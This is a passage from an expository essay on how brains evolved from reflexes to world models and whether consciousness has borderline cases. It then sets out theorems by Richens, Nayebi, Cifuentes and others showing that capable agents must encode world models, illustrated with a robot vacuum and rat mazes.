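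The efficiency argument is less developed for laminated and reflective brains. In a laminated brain, several systems can share one representation instead of each keeping a copy, although they may interfere with one another. A reflective brain can learn not only the answer to a task but also a better way of working on it. Barron and colleagues present all these explanations as possible histories, because brains rarely leave fossils detailed enough to check them.

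### Where prediction enters

On this account, predicting the results of actions begins with loops. When a fly turns 30 degrees to the left, everything it sees shifts 30 degrees to the right. If its brain sends a copy of the turning command back to the visual system, the visual system can subtract the expected shift. If the scene shifts 35 degrees, the remaining 5 must come from something outside the fly.

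A circuit that does this contains information about the outcome of an action, so it is a world model in a very narrow sense. It predicts the outcome of only the turn the fly is already making. To compare two turns, the fly would need to send each command to the predicting circuit without sending it to the muscles. A simple form of planning could therefore have evolved when a circuit that already cancelled the effects of movement gained a way to block the movement itself. Barron and colleagues say that recurrent brains can make elementary predictions of this kind, and that laminated brains can make detailed ones about other animals' actions as well as their own.

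Living animals may not fit this division neatly. If spiders have recurrent brains like those of insects, the evidence that jumping spiders plan suggests that recurrence can support more than elementary prediction. The distinction between centralised and recurrent brains is also not sharp. The brain of the roundworm *C. elegans* has some loops, but Barron and colleagues call it centralised because information mostly passes through it in one direction.

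Their theory allows for unclear boundaries, because a transition in their sense need not be sudden or even noticeable. The first animals with looped brains may have behaved exactly as their ancestors did, but with fewer neurons. Working memory might have evolved in their descendants millions of years later. Evidence that lineages without loops evolved the same abilities just as readily would count against the theory.

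Barron and colleagues also expect transitions to be hard to reverse, since an older architecture can't easily perform the newer functions. This is at best a tendency, because reversals do seem to happen. Birch and colleagues note that penis worms, a group of burrowing marine animals, seem to have lost their brains and kept a simpler nervous system. An animal that comes to need less behaviour may benefit from losing its brain, which uses a lot of energy.

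### Coordination before neurons

Barron and colleagues start with the first nervous systems. Nejad Kourki adds an earlier step, which he calls "transition zero", when groups of unspecialised cells began to act as one body. He describes three stages. In collective coordination, all the cells adjust to one another through touch or chemicals. In specialised coordination, some cells, such as neurons, take over coordinating the others. In integrated coordination, these cells join to form larger structures such as nerve cords and brains.

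Living organisms illustrate the earliest stage. Choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, can form colonies whose cells change shape together, altering the flow of water that brings them bacteria to eat. Sponges have no neurons or specialised muscle cells, but they can contract their whole bodies and "sneeze" out waste. Placozoans, tiny flat animals, fold themselves over microbes to make a temporary stomach. The cells on their upper surface do much of the contracting and signal to one another. Nejad Kourki still counts this as collective coordination because these cells also have other jobs, so they are not fully specialised for coordinating the body.

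Nejad Kourki also changes the criterion for a transition, requiring a new unit of organisation rather than a new unit of reproduction. A brain meets this criterion because it does a job its cells once did separately, even though it doesn't reproduce by itself. This keeps Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's idea that parts form a larger whole but drops the requirement that the whole reproduce. The new criterion fits Barron and colleagues' decentralised and centralised architectures well, but it fits the later ones less well because a brain can acquire loops without acquiring a new organ.

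The origin of world models might also fail to meet Nejad Kourki's criterion for a transition. It would meet the criterion if world models began when a new brain region took over comparing actions. But evidence from the rat's striatum suggests that an old circuit might produce flexible choices just because it receives a new kind of input. That change could greatly affect what a lineage evolved next without creating a new unit.

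A body can also coordinate without predicting. A sponge can contract in response to dirt without any information about what contracting will achieve. Transition zero explains how a large body came to behave as a unit, as a single bacterium already did. The move from reacting to modelling could have come much later.

### Where could experience have begun?

We can easily imagine an animal that is only partly capable of trace conditioning, since it might succeed when the gap between the two stimuli is half a second and fail when it is two seconds. Many philosophers find it much harder to imagine an animal that only partly has experiences, because even a faint experience is still an experience.

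The philosopher Michael Tye turned this thought into a dilemma in his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. If consciousness depends entirely on some physical or functional state, such as information being widely available in the brain, then it should have borderline cases, because all the states that scientists have proposed have them. But Tye argues that we can't conceive of a borderline case of consciousness, and that the best explanation is that there are none. In their review *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Mendelovici and Bourget reduce the problem to two seemingly incompatible claims, that materialism is true of consciousness and that consciousness is sharp.

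For evolution, this means that experience should have appeared at some exact moment, although nothing in the gradual growth of brains indicates when. Tye answers that a basic form of consciousness never began. He calls it consciousness\* and attributes it to the fundamental particles of matter. A rock's particles have it but the rock doesn't, because consciousness\* passes to a larger thing only if that thing's parts form representations ready to guide action. On this view, the content of experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain, is what evolved gradually.

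But Tye accepts that it can be vague whether an animal's parts are arranged in this way. The Notre Dame review of Tye's book therefore objects that his own theory has the problem it was meant to solve. If it is vague whether a worm's parts are arranged in the right way, it should also be vague whether consciousness\* passes to the worm. Mendelovici and Bourget make the same objection, which seems strong.

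They also point out that a materialist could keep consciousness sharp by choosing an exact physical boundary. For example, one theory links consciousness to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, and a materialist could set the range at 39.12409825 to 40.185282624. That would rule out borderline cases, but someone would have to explain why a rhythm just outside the range produces no experience at all. A tiny physical difference would also make what seems like an enormous difference to the animal.

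Schwitzgebel accepts that consciousness has borderline cases. He considers four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious things from the rest, or some cases are borderline. He sets aside the first two, which most scientists and philosophers reject, and argues against a sharp line.

If consciousness begins at a sharp line, many properties could change together there, as they do when water freezes. But attention, memory and brain activity don't always change together when people fall asleep or go under an anaesthetic, and abilities vary roughly continuously across animals. Consciousness could instead switch on while everything else stayed almost the same, but then it would hardly affect what animals do, and few people believe it has so little effect.

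Or the line could be sharp but small, like the difference between having one penny and having no money. The first conscious animal would have had the smallest possible experience, so its arrival would have made almost no difference. Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to say which animal this could be. A lizard has complex vision, so it would be odd if it experienced only a single grey dot, and the same goes for an ant or a snail. A creature with so little experience would have to be so simple that almost everything would count as conscious.

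He then replies to the objection that borderline consciousness is inconceivable. People who try to conceive of it usually imagine what it would be like. But in a borderline case there is no definite fact about whether it is like anything, so whatever they imagine won't be a borderline case. Similarly, someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only clearly bald people would see no borderline cases of baldness, but that would be no reason to deny that they exist. The reply removes the main reason for ruling out borderline cases of consciousness, though it doesn't prove that there are any.

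The history of the concept of life also helps his case. In the nineteenth century many people thought living things contained a vital force, which a thing either had or lacked. Biologists gave up that idea and now accept viruses as borderline cases of life. Tye answers that consciousness is different, because giving it up in the same way would mean nobody had ever felt anything. But the Notre Dame review points out that we can give up the belief that experience has a sharp boundary without giving up experience.

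Experience could have begun sharply even though world modelling grew smoothly, if it came with the first trace of information about where an animal's actions lead. An animal that weighs future visits even slightly has some of this information, while one that relies only on stored rewards has none. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) describes a similar view, on which any amount of consciousness above zero is enough to make a being conscious. But an animal with only a trace of a world model could still have excellent eyesight, and it isn't clear why its experience should be as slight as its foresight.

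Schwitzgebel suggests that if consciousness requires flexible learning like a bee's, land snails and slugs may be borderline cases. Pond snails can do second-order conditioning with simple tastes, but Birch and colleagues know of no experiments on whether they can tell compound patterns apart. Such experiments could show which of the five abilities a snail has, and to what extent. If a snail had some of them only weakly, Schwitzgebel could accept that there is no definite answer to whether it is conscious, while Tye would have to hold that it either is or isn't.

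## Proofs that capable agents must hold a world model, from 2021

In a 2021 online discussion, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant wrote that he was confused about whether *E. coli* differs in kind from a human being. One can predict the bacterium fairly well, as one can a person, by imagining that it searches through its possible actions for a good one, but nothing in the bacterium carries out such a search. Garrabrant felt that the mechanism mattered more than the behaviour, but he thought researchers were much closer to defining agency by behaviour.

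Someone replied that the difference in kind is that a person's world model explicitly includes that person. The next task, in this view, was to infer an agent's probable internal structure from what it has to be good at. In the same year Wentworth, who had repaired the good regulator theorem, proposed searching for results of this type, which he called selection theorems.

*Why agents are powerful* (Kokotajlo, 2022) follows up a six-level ranking of agents that Kokotajlo had posted on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site. The lower levels resemble Dennett's four kinds of creature, with imitation as a separate level. Agents at the top two levels also learn better ways of thinking. Like Dennett's scheme, the ranking classifies agents by their methods, so an observer who sees only behaviour can't always tell where an animal belongs. A selection theorem could help by showing that some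 behaviour is possible only for an agent that has certain information.

### What the agent has to be able to do

Richens and colleagues proved such a theorem in 2025. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, each of which leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. They also assume that some series of actions can get the agent from any state to any other, which excludes anything irreversible, including death.

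A sub-goal is a set of states to reach, or actions to take, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can consist of several sub-goals in order, and can include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, this one has to succeed at least 45% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent learned or how it works inside.

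### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets over a door sill on 70% of its tries. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the robot either-or goals. For example, the robot must either turn left now and then get over the sill at most six times in its next ten tries, or turn right now and then get over it more than six times. The first turn only shows which alternative the robot is pursuing. The robot can't influence the result by trying less hard, because the goal specifies the action it must take at the sill.

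The experimenter repeats this with other numbers in place of six:

| Number *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at seven, so the experimenter estimates the chance at 7/10. Any true chance between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, and more tries would narrow this range. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might choose wrongly at six or seven but not at five or eight, because only at six and seven is the worse alternative more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It would switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

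Richens and colleagues prove that, for any agent that meets their conditions, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each try takes two sub-goals, one for acting at the sill and one for the result, and the first turn takes another, so ten tries need a depth of 21. For a perfect agent and an action that succeeds half the time, the formula gives these limits:

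| Depth *n* | Tries | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 |

An error limit of 0.71 is no constraint, because always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. But even a poor agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 2,001, the error is again at most 0.05. Rare events are harder to recover. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, the limit at depth 201 is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself, so a competent agent need not have learned that the outcome ever happens.

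To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents explored it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the probabilities recovered from an agent's choices were off by an average of 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. Goals deeper than that did not reduce the error further. Much of the remaining error probably came from gaps in the agents' own knowledge. They had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and a frequency based on 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03 if the true probability is 0.2.

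Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the method still worked. These agents already had explicit models and planned with them, so the test is good evidence that the method finds an existing model. It doesn't show whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that good average performance is enough, even if the agent sometimes chooses at random. He treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better alternative's chance exceeds one half by *m*, and the agent picks the worse one with probability *w*, its failure rate on that bet is

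$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an 80% chance, *m* is 0.3 and δ is 0.75*w*, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.075 bets wrongly one time in ten. If the chance is 51%, an agent that always bets wrongly still has a failure rate of only about 0.04. To perform well, an agent must therefore know which outcome is more likely when the chances are lopsided, but not when they are nearly even.

### Agents with only immediate goals

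When a bacterium tumbles, it seems to be responding to the next second or so, not pursuing a series of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues have a second theorem about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. They assume that the agent is the best possible one for every goal its first action must achieve at the next step, and they assume nothing about how it handles longer goals. They prove that nobody could use such an agent's policy to put any limit on the probability of any outcome.

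In their proof, such an agent needs only the action most likely to lead from each state to each set of target states, and a table could list these actions. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every table would be equally good whatever the probabilities of those effects were, so no table can rule out any value between 0 and 1 for them.

The policy still reveals how the actions rank. Suppose the robot gets over the sill 90% of the time if it approaches fast and 60% of the time if it approaches slowly. It goes fast if its goal is to be on the other side at the next step, and slowly if its goal is to stay on this side. It would make the same choices if the chances were 20% and 10%, and it could make them if both were 50%. An observer can therefore conclude that going fast is at least as likely to get the robot over as going slowly, but not how likely either is. The theorem rules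 out inferring numerical limits on single probabilities, but not inferring this ranking.

A ranking is information about the outcomes of actions, and it lets one predict that going fast will work at least as often as the alternative. So the agent has no world model by the numerical standard of Richens and colleagues, but it has a very slight one by the looser definition used here. The theorem doesn't prove that such an agent can do without any information about what its actions do.

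The theorem also doesn't determine what such an agent would store in practice. The 20-state test world has over a million possible sets of target states, so a full table would have about 21 million entries, but there are only 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent with limited memory that had to deal with all those targets might do better to store the probabilities, even though its goals don't strictly require them. An animal with three or four immediate needs would not have this reason to store them.

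### Is the line sharp?

The guarantee that an agent has a world model strengthens gradually as its goals get longer, even though the two theorems together seem to draw a sharp line between agents with immediate goals, which need no model, and agents with longer goals, which need one. At depth 2 the guarantee is empty, because there isn't room for a single try at the sill. At depth 3 there is room for one, and the robot's choice shows only whether it is more likely than not to get over. After that, the largest possible error shrinks smoothly, and no depth stands out as the one at which the model becomes accurate.

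An agent with an immediate goal compares two actions that might produce the same outcome. If the goal is a longer either-or one, the agent may have to judge whether a single action is more likely to succeed or fail, which means knowing whether the probability of success, *P*, is above or below one half. The policy must then reveal a different kind of information, though the amount can be tiny at first.

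It doesn't depend on looking further ahead, however. Nayebi describes bets in which the agent chooses between relying on an action to succeed and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Each bet can be about the next step. Suppose an experimenter offers the robot ten such choices, with tickets that win 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of the time. A robot that gets over the sill 70% of the time should prefer the sill to the seven worst tickets, which shows that its chance is between 65% and 75%. A rat that chooses between two certain pellets and an uncertain ten faces a similar comparison. If it tries to get as many pellets as it can, its choice shows whether it treats the chance of ten as above 20%.

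Long-term goals are therefore only one way to make an agent's choices depend on a probability. Animals could need fairly accurate information about single steps long before their lineage evolved the ability to plan a series of them.

### What stored values reveal

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that one can often recover a world model even from an agent that relies on stored values, though a rat that chooses this way seems to be the clearest case of an agent without one. They take the relation between values that model-based choice uses and apply it in reverse, treating the values as known and working out where the actions must lead.

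In the maze with two boxes, turning left had a stored value of 10 and turning right a value of 2. Someone who knows these values and what each box is worth to the rat can infer that the left turn leads to X, because only X is worth ten. This inference would fail if both boxes held ten pellets. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without chance, the values for a single goal are enough, provided that no two places have the same combination of reward and value.

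This is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three boxes hold ten, six and two pellets, and the left turn has a stored value of 6. The turn might always lead to the box with six pellets, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. If the rat also stores values for water, and only the box with six pellets has water, the left turn's value for water distinguishes the two cases. In general, the theorem for worlds with chance requires at least as many goals as states, and the goals must differ enough from one another.

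In simulations on a map of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when movement was predictable. Four goals were enough when a wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when it was sometimes teleported at random. The team also trained agents to move a simulated arm to four target positions. Plans made using the recovered model were nearly optimal even for reaching particular rotation speeds, which were never a training goal.

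These results weaken the claim that model-free and model-based agents differ in what information they contain, but the two still behave differently. When the experimenter empties X, a rat that relies on stored values still turns left, although an observer could work out from those values where the turn leads. The rat has a model in the sense that one can be recovered from its values, but it has no way to use that model when choosing.

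### Worlds that the agent cannot fully see

The 2025 theorem doesn't cover a rat at a junction, because the rat can't see the whole maze. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and may choose at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for its first turn could succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about any world model.

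Cifuentes's result holds even for an agent that sees nothing, which he admits is somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because his goals concern the real state of the world and have no time limit, so a blind robot can wander at random until it has bumped into the sill ten times, without ever noticing. Only its first turn requires knowledge. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal and know nothing about the world. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow agents might make the theorem false. Since a real animal can't take unlimited time or pursue goals it can't detect, this extension has little bearing on rats.

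His other improvement is more useful because it works with much simpler goals. For agents that don't choose at random, it only has to offer choices such as getting over the sill three times in a row or failing once. A perfect robot with a 70% chance of getting over the sill would choose the three successes, which have a 34% chance, over the failure, which has a 30% chance. It would choose one failure over four successes in a row, which have a 24% chance. These two choices are enough to show that its chance of getting over the sill is between about 68% and 72%.

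Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that one can repeatedly reset the world and return the agent to the same history for another question. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts what it will observe. The resets needn't be exact, since accepting a close match adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of trials. A psychologist can similarly return a rat to the start of a maze, but can't erase its memory of the last run.

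Nayebi also aims at predictions of what the agent will observe, and he proves that memory is necessary. Suppose a rat reaches a junction that looks identical in two mazes. 80% of the time, the food is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other. If the rat's earlier experience leaves its memory in the same state in both mazes, it will turn left equally often in both. Averaged over the two mazes, it will find the food half the time, while the best possible agent would find it 80% of the time. A rat that does better than half must have stored something that distinguishes the mazes.

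The same reasoning implies that *E. coli* needs some record like methylation, but that record only has to distinguish a rise in concentration from a fall. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states when none of its goals depend on the difference.

### Few goals, and models that may go unused

These proofs assume an agent that accepts a great many goals as instructions. *E. coli* has a small number of built-in goals, such as moving towards some chemicals and away from others, and can't be given new ones, such as passing a certain spot at most six times in ten. The theorems therefore don't show whether it has a world model. Rats are only a little easier to instruct. An experimenter can make a rat hungry or thirsty, or teach it what reward each of several levers gives, and could perhaps use the levers to offer it gambles.

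*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent competent at only a limited set of intended outcomes must have a partial world model, which covers the actions that matter for those outcomes. This fits a gradual view, because the model may have to cover more of the world as the agent acquires more goals. The theorem still isn't about bacteria, since it also requires the agent to perform well on long series of sub-goals.

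Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem bears on evolution. Some biologists trace advanced cognition to unpredictable food or complicated social lives, but Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal might need a world model just to solve simple navigation tasks at the first attempt, when a mistake could kill it. But their proof assumes that every state can be left again, which excludes death. The theorem also starts from an agent that is already competent at many goals, whereas natural selection favours animals that merely do better than their rivals. In Mugan and MacIver's simulated open water, prey that acted from habit did as well as prey that planned. The theorem doesn't explain why some lineages came to pursue many different goals.

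An agent's failure, like that of an overtrained rat with spoiled food, is also poor evidence that it has no model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, in which case their method could miss the model.

Success also doesn't show that an agent uses a model. The perfect robot's first turn is right for each number from 0 to 6 and left for each number from 7 to 10. From a strip of paper listing these eleven turns, a reader could work out the robot's chance at the sill to within about 0.06, even though the strip does no planning. A written list for every possible goal would be far too long for any real agent because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A model is an obvious alternative, though the theorems don't show that it is the only one.

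To find out, one has to examine the mechanism, as Garrabrant wanted. An experimenter could alter whatever inside the robot seems to store its chance of getting over the sill, then repeat all the questions. If the robot uses a model, every choice that depends on this chance should change, whereas altering one entry in a stored list would change only one answer. Richens and colleagues warn that tests of this sort risk circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts correctly to such a change must already have a causal model. That is a problem for proving that agents need models, but much less of a problem for testing whether a particular animal uses the information it has.
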